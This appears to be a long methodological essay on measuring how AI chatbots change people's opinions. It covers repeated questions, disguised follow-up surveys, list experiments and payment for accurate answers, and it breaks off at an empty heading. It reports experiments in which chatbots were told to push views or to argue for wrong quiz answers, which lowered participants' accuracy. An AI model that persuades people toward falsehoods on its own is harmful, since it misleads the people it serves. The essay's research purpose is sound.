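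AI persuasion studies often have larger effects, which changes this calculation. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 SD, or 12.5 points on a scale with an SD of 25. If repeating the question shrinks the effect by a fifth, the estimate will be 2.5 points too low on average, however many people take part. With the same assumptions about precision and only 400 participants, the single-question estimate would be off by about 2 points on average and the repeated-question estimate by about 2.5. A large study of a strongly persuasive chatbot may therefore be more accurate with a single question. Detecting a difference of one or two points between chatbots still requires the precision that a first rating adds.

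### When asking again invites a change

The 20% figure may not apply to chatbots, because another pair of experiments found distortion in the opposite direction. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) reports experiments in which nearly 4,000 Americans read short arguments about statehood for Washington, D.C., or about government negotiation of drug prices. Some participants read one argument and answered once. Others gave an opinion first, then read two arguments in random order and answered the same question after each.

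| Argument | Change in support, asked once (percentage points) | Change in support, asked repeatedly (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 | +9.5 |
| D.C. has elected corrupt officials | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Price negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 | −51 |

Only the difference in the last row is clearly larger than chance would explain. It is also large enough to reverse the political conclusion. After reading the argument, 72% of those who answered once still supported negotiation, compared with 42% of those who answered repeatedly.

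McDonald and Hanmer suggest that getting new information and then the same question again can feel like an invitation to revise. They also suggest that people may assume nobody would ask the same thing twice, and so treat the second question as a request to rate the argument. A participant who thinks "that's a fair point about new drugs" then reports less support for negotiation, even if their overall opinion has hardly changed.

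A chatbot experiment has features of both tests. As in McDonald and Hanmer's test, participants see a one-sided case between two identical questions, so they may take the second question as an invitation to revise their answer. But the conversation takes much longer than reading a sentence, so participants have more time to forget their first number and are also more likely to have changed their minds. Researchers can't use either result to correct an existing chatbot study.

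A researcher can measure the distortion by randomly leaving out the first rating for some participants in both the persuasive and the control group. This takes a large sample. Under the assumptions in the first table, with 1,000 people answering once and 1,000 answering twice, the difference between the two estimated effects has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. A team running tens of thousands of conversations has enough participants for this check, but a small team will probably have to choose one design and justify it.

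### Asking the first question days earlier

A separate first survey keeps part of the gain in precision and makes the first answer harder to remember. It can also hide the topic, for example by including a question about rent control among twenty on different policies. When participants return for the conversation, they haven't just stated a position to defend or revise.

Some people will not return for the second survey. This costs money, but it doesn't bias the comparison if the researcher assigns people to groups only when they return. The sample may become less typical of the public, since people who return tend to be more reliable or more interested. News can also change opinions between the surveys, but on average it affects both groups alike, so it mostly weakens the correlation between people's first and second answers.

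A separate survey is the best default for an issue on which participants might feel watched. Jordan and colleagues exempt very sensitive topics from their advice because a first question could increase the pressure to give a respectable answer. None of their experiments was sensitive enough to test this. If a separate survey is impossible, asking only afterwards is safer on such topics than asking twice in ten minutes.

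### Several conversations per person

Some researchers save more money by giving each participant both the persuasive and the control conversation. Half have the persuasive one first, the other half have the control one first, and everyone answers the question after each. The first conversation may still affect the answer after the second, a problem called carryover.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out the resulting error. Let τ be the true average effect, and let δ be the average carryover from the control chat minus the average carryover from the persuasive chat. Comparing the groups after their first conversation gives τ, comparing them after their second gives τ + δ, and averaging the two comparisons gives

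τ + δ/2

Carryover doesn't bias the average if it is equal in both orders, because δ is then zero, but in a persuasion study it is almost certainly unequal. Suppose the chatbot moves people by 10 points, and those who talked to it first still show 8 points of that change when they answer again after a control chat about travel. The control chat has no carryover, so δ is −8. The first comparison gives 10 points, the second gives 2, and the average is 6.

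Researchers often test for carryover and combine the two rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually weaker than the test for the treatment effect. They added an artificial carryover of 0.20 on a three-point scale to real data from one of Clifford and colleagues' studies, and the test failed to detect it. They still favour the design, provided that researchers give a substantive reason to expect equal carryover and report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Researchers have no such reason when both ratings concern the same issue and the chatbot is supposed to change minds for longer than ten minutes. Using a different issue for each conversation removes most of the problem, though participants may still learn what kind of study they are in.

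### What a delay can show

Asking again after days or weeks gives temporary pressures time to pass. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) made this check prominent in AI persuasion research with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the researchers found no sign of the effect fading over two months.

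Participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. This is evidence against politeness, because a person who only wants to acknowledge the chatbot's effort can do that by lowering one rating. It is weaker evidence against a wish to look sensible, because people with that motive would lower all their ratings.

Persuasion on ordinary political issues seems to fade more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In their later contest between AI and expert humans, about 15% of the AI systems' effect remained after five to ten months. The studies differ in their models, issues and participants, so these figures don't show how a single effect fades over time.

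How long to wait before repeating the question depends on the decision the attitude is supposed to influence. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points out of 100 towards her, and chatbots in the other two countries moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In a study like this, the last question should come as close to polling day as possible, because an effect that has gone by then can't change a vote.

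An effect that lasts for weeks is hard to attribute to momentary politeness, since few people would feel rude for disagreeing with a chatbot they met in the spring. But two sources of misreporting can survive the delay:

- A participant may remember the answer they gave after the conversation and repeat it. If they raised their rating from 30 to 36 out of courtesy, they may stay in the mid-30s to be consistent. Few will remember the number after a month, judging by how many of Jordan and colleagues' participants had lost track within minutes, but they may well remember having agreed.
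- A participant may recognise the researchers. An invitation from the same account, with the same university logo and the same slider, brings back the original study and any guess about what its authors wanted.

Participants who don't return can also distort the result. Suppose 70% of the sample returns and the remaining effect among them is 6 points. If the chatbot had no lasting effect on the other 30%, the average effect across the whole sample is 4.2 points. Researchers should report how many people returned from each group. To calculate the share of the effect that remained, they should divide the later effect by the immediate effect among the same people. Otherwise a change in who is answering can look like persistence or decay.

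### Disguising the follow-up

A disguised follow-up addresses the second of these problems by presenting the later survey as an unrelated study. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used one after an experiment on American support for Ukraine, run by the ZEW economic research centre in Germany. The 811 participants first chose a position on a seven-point scale from stopping all support to doing "whatever it takes" to help Ukraine win. The midpoint was to keep support at its current level, and Walter excluded everyone who chose it. The rest then had up to six minutes with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to move people towards the midpoint, and the other to confirm their existing view.

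Participants described a favourite holiday as a distraction, then answered the question again. Of those who had used the depolarising chatbot, 32.8% moved towards the centre, compared with 9.1% of the control group. The chatbot group's average distance from the centre fell by 0.39 steps more than the control group's. Walter reports this as a reduction in polarisation of about 20 percentage points. It is probably easier to understand as a reduction of about 20 percent, since participants started between one and three steps from the centre and 0.39 is about a fifth of a two-step distance.

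The control chat probably enlarged that difference. Everyone started away from the midpoint, so some ordinary drift back towards it was likely, and the control chatbot was instructed to prevent people from changing their opinions.

Participants who wanted to be agreeable also had an obvious answer to give, because the depolarising chatbot was instructed to make plain that it considered the moderate position best, and to make sure that participants liked it. Walter argues instead that the desirable answer was unclear, since people might admire either open-mindedness or firmness. Walter also points out that the effect, at 0.42 SD, is more than three times a typical demand effect of 0.13 SD. But that figure comes from de Quidt and colleagues' weak instructions, and their strong instructions moved answers by more than 0.42 SD on average.

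The follow-up is better evidence. About a month later, Walter invited the same people to a survey that had a new header, layout and colour scheme and came from a differently named account on the recruitment site Prolific. Walter repeated the original question about Ukraine among filler questions. About 70% of the sample took part, and the depolarising chatbot's effect was still statistically significant. The immediate effect had been nearly the same among those who returned as in the full sample, so the later result was not simply due to dropout among people the chatbot had failed to move.

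Participants who believed the second survey was a new study had no reason to please the first study's researchers, but it is less certain how many believed this. The second survey repeated the same question and seven answer options, and a person who had spent six minutes arguing about Ukraine might notice them. Walter writes only that participants "might not recognize any connection".

### Building one

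Walter followed recommendations by the economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth, who developed the method in studies of attitudes to immigration and race. Their procedure, with some additions for a chatbot study, is as follows:

1. Choose a recruitment company that can invite the same people again, and get their consent at the start to being contacted for further studies. Ask the ethics committee to approve the disguise along with the delayed debriefing.
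2. Run the survey under a different sponsor name, which should belong to a real colleague or research group. Write a new consent form, and send an invitation that mentions only the pay and the expected length.
3. Change everything visible, including the logo, colours, fonts and the style of the instructions.
4. Begin with questions about age, education and so on, as a new study would. Then place the target question among perhaps fifteen others on unrelated issues. It should keep its original wording so that the answers are comparable, and the other questions should share its answer scale so that it doesn't stand out.
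5. Invite both groups on the same days for the same pay. Use no chatbot in this survey.
6. At the very end, ask what participants think the survey was about, and then whether it reminded them of any earlier study. The open question has to come first, because the second one gives the connection away.

The last step shows how well the disguise worked. It is better to report the result for everyone, along with the share in each group who saw through the disguise, than to exclude those who did. People whom the chatbot impressed are more likely to remember the topic, so excluding them would remove persuaded participants from one group and hardly anyone from the other.

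Randomising the disguise itself gives a more direct answer. Half of the participants receive the disguised survey, and the other half receive an open follow-up from the original team on the same date. Some invented results show what this would add:

| Survey | Difference between persuasive and control groups (points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 12 |
| One month later, openly from the same team | 7 |
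| One month later, disguised | 5 |

The two later surveys differ only in whether participants know who is asking, so the 2-point gap between them is an estimate of the misreporting that the original study still causes after a month. The fall from 12 to 7 remains ambiguous, because participants may have forgotten the arguments or may no longer be answering out of politeness. A third group could receive the disguised survey after only a day or two, when people have forgotten less. If the effect had already dropped to 6 points by then, politeness during the original session would become a more likely explanation, though people do forget some arguments overnight. A survey that soon is harder to disguise and needs more filler questions.

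Participants in a disguised survey still answer through an account that can identify them, and they may want to impress the researcher. If the chatbot has persuaded someone of a view they are ashamed of, they have as much reason to hide it from the second research team as from the first.

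## Hiding individual answers with list experiments

A list experiment gives people a safer way to reveal a view they are ashamed of. They say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so the researcher can estimate how common the view is without learning who holds it.

### How the method works

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, describe a well-known list from the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey in the United States. Interviewers read these items, shortened here, to a random part of the sample and asked how many of them made the person angry or upset:

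1. A higher federal tax on petrol
2. Athletes earning more than a million dollars
3. Big companies polluting the environment

The rest of the sample heard the same three items and a fourth, a black family moving in next door. The estimate is a subtraction:

share upset by the fourth item = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

Because interviewers assigned the lists at random, the three shared items should upset both groups equally on average. Each person upset by the fourth item, a black neighbour, adds one to the long-list total. If the long list averaged 2.3 and the short list 2.1, about 20% of people would be upset by a black neighbour.

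*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives counts from a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. People who heard a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing posters, reported having had 1.73 of them on average. The average was 1.93 among people whose list also included receiving money from a party or politician, which implies that 20% had received some. It was 1.96 among people whose extra item was voting for someone because of such money, which implies that 23% had done so. The true share who voted because of the money can't exceed the share who received it, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

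When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money as the list experiment indicated, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote. Participants in a persuasion study may likewise readily say that they talked to a chatbot but hide that it changed their mind.

Statisticians proposed a variant of the method in 1979, and Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method itself as the "item count technique" in a 1984 dissertation. It became well known in political science through work by James Kuklinski and colleagues in the 1990s. In *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"*, Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens (1997) used a less obtrusive measure than ordinary surveys and found that prejudice in the South was still high, although ordinary surveys had suggested that white Southerners' racial attitudes had come to resemble those of other white Americans.

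### The two assumptions

Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, define the two assumptions that the subtraction needs besides random assignment:

- **No design effect.** Adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people answer the other items. This would fail if someone who had just heard about a black neighbour decided that athletes' salaries were too trivial to count.
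- **No lying.** People to whom the sensitive item applies include it in their count.

Researchers can partly test for design effects by looking for impossible results. Anyone who counts every item on the long list must also agree with every item on the short one. So if 5% of the long-list group count every item on their list, at least 5% of the short-list group should too, apart from chance. Blair and Imai developed a formal test for such contradictions. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) points out that no such test exists for lying, because the researcher doesn't know the truthful answers.

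People are most likely to lie when the list fails to hide their answer. In a ceiling effect, a person upset by all four items in the 1991 list may say "three", because the true answer, "four", would reveal that they object to a black neighbour. A floor effect can occur when hardly anyone would count any of the control items, the ordinary statements that both lists share, because even an answer of "one" then suggests that the person counted the sensitive item.

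Ceiling effects bias a persuasion estimate less than one might expect. Suppose 5% of participants agree with all the control items, and any of them who are persuaded by the chatbot hide it. If persuasion is equally common in the rest of the sample, the list experiment underestimates the effect by 5%, so a 10-point effect would appear as 9.5 points. The underestimate would be larger if the people who agreed with all the control items were also easier to persuade.

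### Using a list to measure persuasion

In a persuasion study, the researcher randomly gives half of the persuasive group and half of the control group the short list, and everyone else the long one. For a chatbot that argues for the death penalty in Britain, the list could be:

1. The government should own the railways.
2. Private companies should run more health services.
3. Voting should be compulsory.
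4. The clocks should stay on summer time all year.
5. The government should bring back the death penalty for murder. (Long list only.)

All five are policies, so the last is less conspicuous. The first two appeal to different people, which keeps most counts away from the ends and makes them vary less. Some invented results show how the calculation works:

| | Short list, average count | Long list, average count | Support implied by the lists | Support when asked directly |
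|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chat | 1.80 | 2.10 | 30% | 22% |
| Persuasive chat | 1.85 | 2.27 | 42% | 42% |
| Effect of persuasion | | | 12 points | 20 points |

The list estimate of persuasion is the difference between the two differences, (2.27 − 1.85) − (2.10 − 1.80) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The short-list averages are subtracted because the conversation can change answers to the control items too. Here the short-list average rose by 0.05, perhaps because people who had been agreeable for 15 minutes kept agreeing when they answered the list.

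The direct question shows an effect of 20 points. If the list works, 8 of those points come from a change in misreporting. In the control group, 30% supported the death penalty but only 22% admitted it. The chatbot persuaded another 12%, and its arguments also seem to have made existing supporters comfortable admitting their view.

Participants should answer the list before any direct question. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro report a pretest in which people refused indirect questions about politics more often after being asked a direct one. The researcher can limit the direct question to the short-list groups, who have not yet seen the sensitive statement.

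Other results would call for different interpretations:

| Direct question | List | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | Similar effect | The chatbot changed private attitudes | Participants helped the researcher on both measures |
| Clear effect | Smaller or no effect | Part or all of the direct effect is misreporting | Careless answers weakened the list |
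| Small or no effect | Clear effect | People hid that the chatbot had persuaded them | The sensitive item changed answers to the others |
| No effect | No effect | The chatbot persuaded few people, if any | The list was too imprecise to detect persuasion |
| Effect in one direction | Effect in the other | People resisted openly but agreed privately | A faulty list, which is worth ruling out first |

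Equal effects can also conceal misreporting that cancels out. Blair and colleagues point out that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. If the chatbot makes one group exaggerate its support and another understate it, the average gap between the methods could be zero. Comparing the gap across groups would reveal this, but it requires an even larger sample.

A list also records only whether people agree with a statement. A shift from strong to mild opposition would show up on a slider from 0 to 100, but not on a list.

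### What it costs

The main practical obstacle is the number of participants. With *N* people in four equal groups and counts that have an SD of 1, each group's average has a standard error of 1/√(N/4), or 2/√N. The persuasion estimate combines four independent averages, which doubles this:

standard error of the list effect = 4/√N

Answers to a direct yes-or-no question have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the researcher compares only two groups of N/2 people, so the standard error is about 1/√N. At the usual 5% significance level, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a 10-point effect therefore takes about 800 people with a direct question and 12,500 with a list.

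The SD of 1 is realistic. With the average variability that Blair and colleagues found in past list experiments, the second figure would be about 11,300. Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. A list study would need about 2,800 to detect an effect of 21 points, the size that Kalla found for a single overt conversation.

But a researcher who wants to separate misreporting from persuasion needs to detect the gap between the two methods. If the direct question shows 15 points and the list shows 10, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 50,000 people.

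Two design changes reduce the required sample size. In a double list, everyone answers two lists with different control items. Each person sees the long version of one, which includes the sensitive item, and the short version of the other, so everyone contributes to both sides of the subtraction. Blair and colleagues estimate that this halves the variance (the square of the standard error) and therefore the required sample. They estimate that well-chosen control items reduce the required sample by 40% to 55%.

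| Method | People needed to detect a 10-point effect | People needed to detect a 5-point gap from the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 800 | Not applicable |
| Standard list | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Double list | 6,300 | 25,000 |
| Better control items | 5,600–7,500 | 23,000–30,000 |
| Double list with better control items | 2,800–3,800 | 11,000–15,000 |

The last row multiplies the savings together, which is optimistic because a typical list may already use some of this advice. Participants in a double list also see the sensitive item in one list but not the other, so they may notice what the researcher is trying to measure.

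Some methods that reduce variance further don't suit persuasion research. Aronow and colleagues combine direct questions with list experiments, using the list only for people who don't admit to the sensitive view when asked directly. This reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in their applications, but it counts everyone who admits to the view as holding it. After a persuasive chat, some participants may say yes out of politeness, and the combined estimate would count them as persuaded.

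Researchers could instead ask about the control items directly in a separate survey some days earlier. Most of the noise in a count comes from these items, and people have little reason to hide their views on summer time. If the earlier answers correlated at 0.7 with the later count, adjusting for them would roughly halve the required sample. The earlier survey would need enough filler questions that participants didn't later spot the one new statement on the long list.

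### How lists have performed

Rosenfeld and colleagues were able to compare a list experiment with official vote results, which is rarely possible. In 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before suggested that it would pass, but it lost by 15 points, apparently because many opponents hid their position. The researchers later telephoned 2,655 voters in 19 counties where official results showed that 65% had voted no.

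When asked directly, only 40% of those who answered yes or no said they had voted no. The simple list estimate was 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 57%. A statistical model of the list answers did somewhat better, with estimates that were 18 points too low on average across the counties, compared with 25 points for the direct question. The list therefore removed less than a third of the misreporting, even though the issue was ideal for this method.

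This list also failed the test for impossible results. In the long-list group, 5% of people counted all five items, while only 2% of the short-list group counted all four. Rosenfeld and colleagues could not explain the difference, which was too large to be chance. A few people giving the highest number without listening properly could have caused it.

Careless answers are a serious problem for lists because they look like agreement. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. Subtracting the averages therefore counts half of these people as supporters of the death penalty, whatever they think. If 10% of people in both the persuasive and control groups answer like this, the false support cancels out when the groups are compared, but a true 10-point effect shrinks to 9.

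If the persuasive chat is more tiring than the control chat, careless answers can create a false effect. Suppose true support is 20% in both groups, but 10% of the control group and 16% of the persuasion group answer at random. The list experiment would then estimate support at 23% in the control group and 24.8% in the persuasion group, a false effect of nearly 2 points.

A placebo item, a statement that almost everyone rejects, can reduce this problem. If the researcher adds a placebo such as "The government should close every public library" to the short list, both lists have five statements, and people who answer at random have the same average count on each. The placebo should not be absurd, or participants may suspect a trick.

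Blair and colleagues compared lists with direct questions in 264 experiments across many topics and found less misreporting than researchers had expected. People overstated support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points on average and understated vote buying by about 8. For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. Only 6 of the 166 lists with enough data failed the design-effect test, although researchers may be less likely to publish or share failures.

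These averages don't prove that people report prejudice honestly, because a list that fails to hide answers will agree with the direct question. The lists were also often small. Blair and colleagues calculate that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth in 98 of the 264 studies. They cautiously conclude that average misreporting of 10 or 15 points is unlikely in most areas. None of these studies measures the extra pressure that a persuasive conversation might create.

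### A participant who wants to help

A list experiment hides individual answers, but participants may still try to give the researcher a good result. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, but 10% of the people who talked to it falsely include the death penalty in their count because they think the researcher hopes they will. The long-list average rises by 0.10, so the estimated effect is 10 points. If the same people would also say yes to a direct question, both methods give the same estimate, and a researcher could easily mistake this agreement for proof that the persuasion was real.

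Masking might discourage some of this help, because participants who want personal credit for cooperating get none from a count that doesn't show which statements they agreed with. But participants who want the study to succeed can still add one to their count, which raises the average as much as answering yes to a direct question. After spending 15 minutes on the death penalty, they will also easily recognize the relevant statement in the list.

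Rosenfeld and colleagues say it is an open question whether masking reduces demand effects in randomised trials. They cite Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on anti-Americanism in Pakistan, in which demand effects could persist even when political attitudes were measured anonymously.

A demand treatment could answer this question. Within the persuasive group, the researcher would randomise both the length of the list and an instruction stating which answer the study expects. Detecting a 10-point response to the instruction would take another 12,500 people in the persuasive group. A cheaper precaution is to put the list in a disguised follow-up, where participants have less reason to help the researcher or hide their views. If 70% of people return, the original study would need about 18,000 participants to detect a remaining effect of 10 points.

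A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no list experiment on people whom an AI system had tried to persuade. Hölbling and colleagues recorded no list experiments among the outcome measures in their meta-analysis either. The closest study, Chupilkin's *Hidden Topics* (2026), tested AI models, so it doesn't show how people answer after a persuasive chat. It gave lists to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 to see whether they would indirectly endorse statements that they rejected when asked directly. Adding a statement that mass surveillance is sometimes justified raised the number of statements that all three models endorsed, while adding a placebo item did not.

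### Other ways to mask an answer

**Randomised response** uses chance to hide each answer. In Mississippi, participants tossed a coin in private and said yes if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. A yes could therefore mean either. With a fair coin, half of the group says yes regardless, so

share who voted yes = 2 × share answering yes − 1

Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes, which implies that 37% voted for the amendment and 63% against, close to the official 65%. This was the most accurate of the methods Rosenfeld and colleagues tested. It also needs fewer participants than a list experiment. If about half of people hold the view, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 2,400 participants.

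However, following the instructions takes effort. About 13% of people refused to answer, and 65% of those who reported an earlier practice toss said it landed on heads. If some people had skipped the toss and answered "heads", the estimate of no votes would fall to 55%. Workers hurrying through a paid online study may be even less inclined to toss a coin.

**The crosswise model**, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, needs no coin. Participants see the sensitive statement beside a harmless one whose frequency the researcher knows, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March", which is true of about a quarter of people. They say whether their answers to the two are the same or different. If 60% say "the same", the share who agree with the sensitive statement is

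(0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (2 × 0.25 − 1) = 30%

Neither reply is obviously the safe one. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 3,100 people. But people who answer at random say "the same" half the time. The formula converts that to 50% agreement, so careless answers inflate the estimate for any rare view.

**Endorsement experiments** avoid asking about the sensitive view. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, people rate an immigration reform, and some are told that Barack Obama or John McCain supports it. Any difference in ratings reflects their opinion of the politician. Rosenfeld and colleagues reversed this by having people rate Mississippi's governor, with or without a reminder that he had campaigned for the amendment. A persuasion study could have participants rate a little-known politician and tell half of them that she supports the death penalty. If the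 chatbot has persuaded people, this information should raise her ratings more, or lower them less, than it does in the control group.

Fewer than 1% of people in Mississippi declined to answer the endorsement question, and its estimates were only about 3 points off on average across the counties. But it was the least precise method, and it relies on a statistical model to turn approval ratings into votes. In a persuasion study it also needs four groups. Detecting a 10-point persuasion effect takes 12,500 people if supporters and opponents of the death penalty differ by one SD in how they respond to the endorsement, and 50,000 if they differ by half an SD.

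People who want to help the researcher can get around all three methods by saying yes whatever the coin shows, choosing the reply that fits agreement, or rating the politician more highly. The last two take more thought to get around, which may deter some people.

### When masking is worth its cost

A list removes some bias and adds a lot of noise, so it gives a better estimate only if the bias is large enough. The direct question's typical error combines its bias with a standard error of 1/√N, while a list that works perfectly has no bias and a standard error of 4/√N. The list is closer to the truth on average, as judged by squared error, when misreporting changes the measured effect by more than

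√15/√N, or about 3.9/√N

| Participants | Misreporting in the effect that justifies a list (points) | Smallest gap between the methods that the study can reliably detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 35 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 25 |
| 5,000 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 5 |

These thresholds are about twice as high as those for estimating how common a view is in a single group. Blair and colleagues put the single-group thresholds at 5.6 points for 1,000 people and 3.9 for 2,000, as corrected in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The table covers only misreporting that differs between the persuasive and control groups, since equal misreporting cancels out.

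Before using a list experiment, a researcher should consider making the direct answer harder to trace. Participants could give their final answer on a separate page that records their group but not their account number. The researcher could no longer link that answer to the participant's first rating, but this method adds no deliberate noise. Randomly giving this page to half of each group would also test whether traceability changes the measured persuasion effect. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between the two versions would take about 12,500 people, a quarter of what a standard list needs.

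A list is worth using for a persuasion study when all of these conditions hold:

1. One answer is embarrassing or dangerous, and participants doubt that an ordinary survey would keep it private.
2. The main worry is that people will hide what they think, and not that they will try to please the researcher.
3. The chatbot could plausibly change how much people hide by more than the threshold for the planned sample.
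4. A less traceable direct question would not be enough.
5. A pilot shows few counts at either end of the scale and no impossible results.

An academic team with 2,000 participants and a chatbot that argues about rail fares should ask participants for their views directly. A company testing whether its model can build sympathy for political violence has a much better reason to use a list experiment, and may be able to run the tens of thousands of conversations that requires. Blair and colleagues add that protecting participants can by itself justify the loss of precision, for example where a government might seize the answers.

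## Paying for accuracy and measuring attitudes indirectly

A list experiment protects people who want to hide a view, but it does little to stop people from giving answers meant to please the researcher. Researchers can reduce both kinds of misreporting by making insincere answers cost participants money, or by measuring something participants don't know how to adjust.

### Paying for correct answers

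Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, mostly under a Republican president. In a 1988 survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) suspected that people who give wrong answers like these often know the right answer, or could work it out if they tried.

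They tested this in two national surveys about economic facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In 2004, some of the 618 participants earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of the 1,511 participants earned $2 per correct answer, and another third read an appeal stating that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy would help the researchers. Both the money and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between the parties, by about half according to an earlier abstract of the paper quoted in Washington Monthly. The appeal costs nothing and gives participants who want to please the researcher a reason to answer accurately.

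Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also found that small payments sharply reduced partisan differences. They paid people for answering "don't know" as well as for correct answers. Without that option, people who don't know have to guess, and many will guess whatever suits their party. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents, anyone less than 40% sure of their best guess earns more on average by admitting ignorance.

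In a persuasion study, paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason to say what they think is right, whichever audience they are answering for. This discourages them from agreeing out of politeness and from hiding a change of mind.

But payment also makes people think harder. Prior and colleagues point out that someone who wants to be accurate may search their memory for longer and rely less on party loyalty when guessing. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews evidence that people construct many of these answers on the spot. When they do, payment leads them to form a more careful belief rather than reveal one they were hiding.

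The economist Bryan Caplan raises a related objection in the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters, like unpaid participants, lose nothing by being wrong. If people vote on their careless partisan beliefs, the unpaid answer is closer than the paid one to the private attitude that guides their choices. Researchers also disagree about how much of the partisan gap is insincere. In *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, Dolan (2020) reports that a later study concluded the differences seem to reflect genuine beliefs.

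An evaluator can measure how much payment changes the chatbot's effect by randomising it. Half of the persuasive group and half of the control group would earn money for correct answers. If the chatbot's effect is 15 percentage points without payment and 10 with it, the 5-point difference comes from misreporting, extra thought, or both. As in the test of less traceable answers, detecting a difference of that size takes about 12,500 people.

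### What a polite answer costs

Payment works only if an insincere answer costs enough to matter, which depends on the type of question. If participants rate how likely a statement is to be true, researchers can pay them with a quadratic scoring rule:

payment = prize × (1 − (truth − stated probability)²)

Here truth is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. People maximize their expected payment by stating the probability they privately believe. If their stated probability differs from their private one by *m*, their expected payment falls by *m*² times the prize. With a $2 prize, a participant who shifts their rating by 10 points (*m* = 0.1) to be polite loses 2 cents on average. Few people will notice that, so paying for accuracy on a slider does little to prevent small, polite changes.

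Giving an insincere answer costs people more when they must choose between two answers. Someone who is 70% sure of one answer has a 30% chance of being right with the other, so switching costs them 40% of the prize on average. For someone who is 55% sure, it costs 10%. People who are close to undecided therefore have the least financial reason not to switch out of politeness, and they are probably also the easiest to persuade.

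### Quiz takers with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compares human and AI persuaders. (Other papers cite the first version as Schoenegger et al., 2025.) In the main experiment, 888 people each took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts of future events.

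A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The others exchanged messages about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

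| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers' accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, which reduced their earnings from those questions. This is strong evidence that Claude changed what people believed, because anyone who privately disagreed with it could have earned more by saying so. Quiz takers also had no obvious way to please the researchers except by answering well.

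Politeness also explains poorly how quiz takers' behaviour changed over the ten questions. They became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers did not clearly decline. People who were just being polite would have had no reason to treat the two differently. This analysis was exploratory, but a similar pattern appeared in a follow-up experiment with the model DeepSeek v3, which replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17.5 points.

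Three limits apply to this evidence:

- **A choice shows only which answer someone thinks is more likely.** Moving from 49% to 51% confidence counts as much as moving from 10% to 90%, so a 15-point fall in accuracy doesn't mean that confidence fell by 15 points.
- **Believing an answer doesn't require understanding it.** Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more when it did. Some may simply have trusted a confident partner. This is informational conformity, so their answers were still sincere.
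- **The quiz gave people little reason to misreport in the first place.** Liu and colleagues note that changing one's mind about these questions was unlikely to have social costs. The result therefore can't show how much misreporting there is when someone discusses immigration or abortion.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

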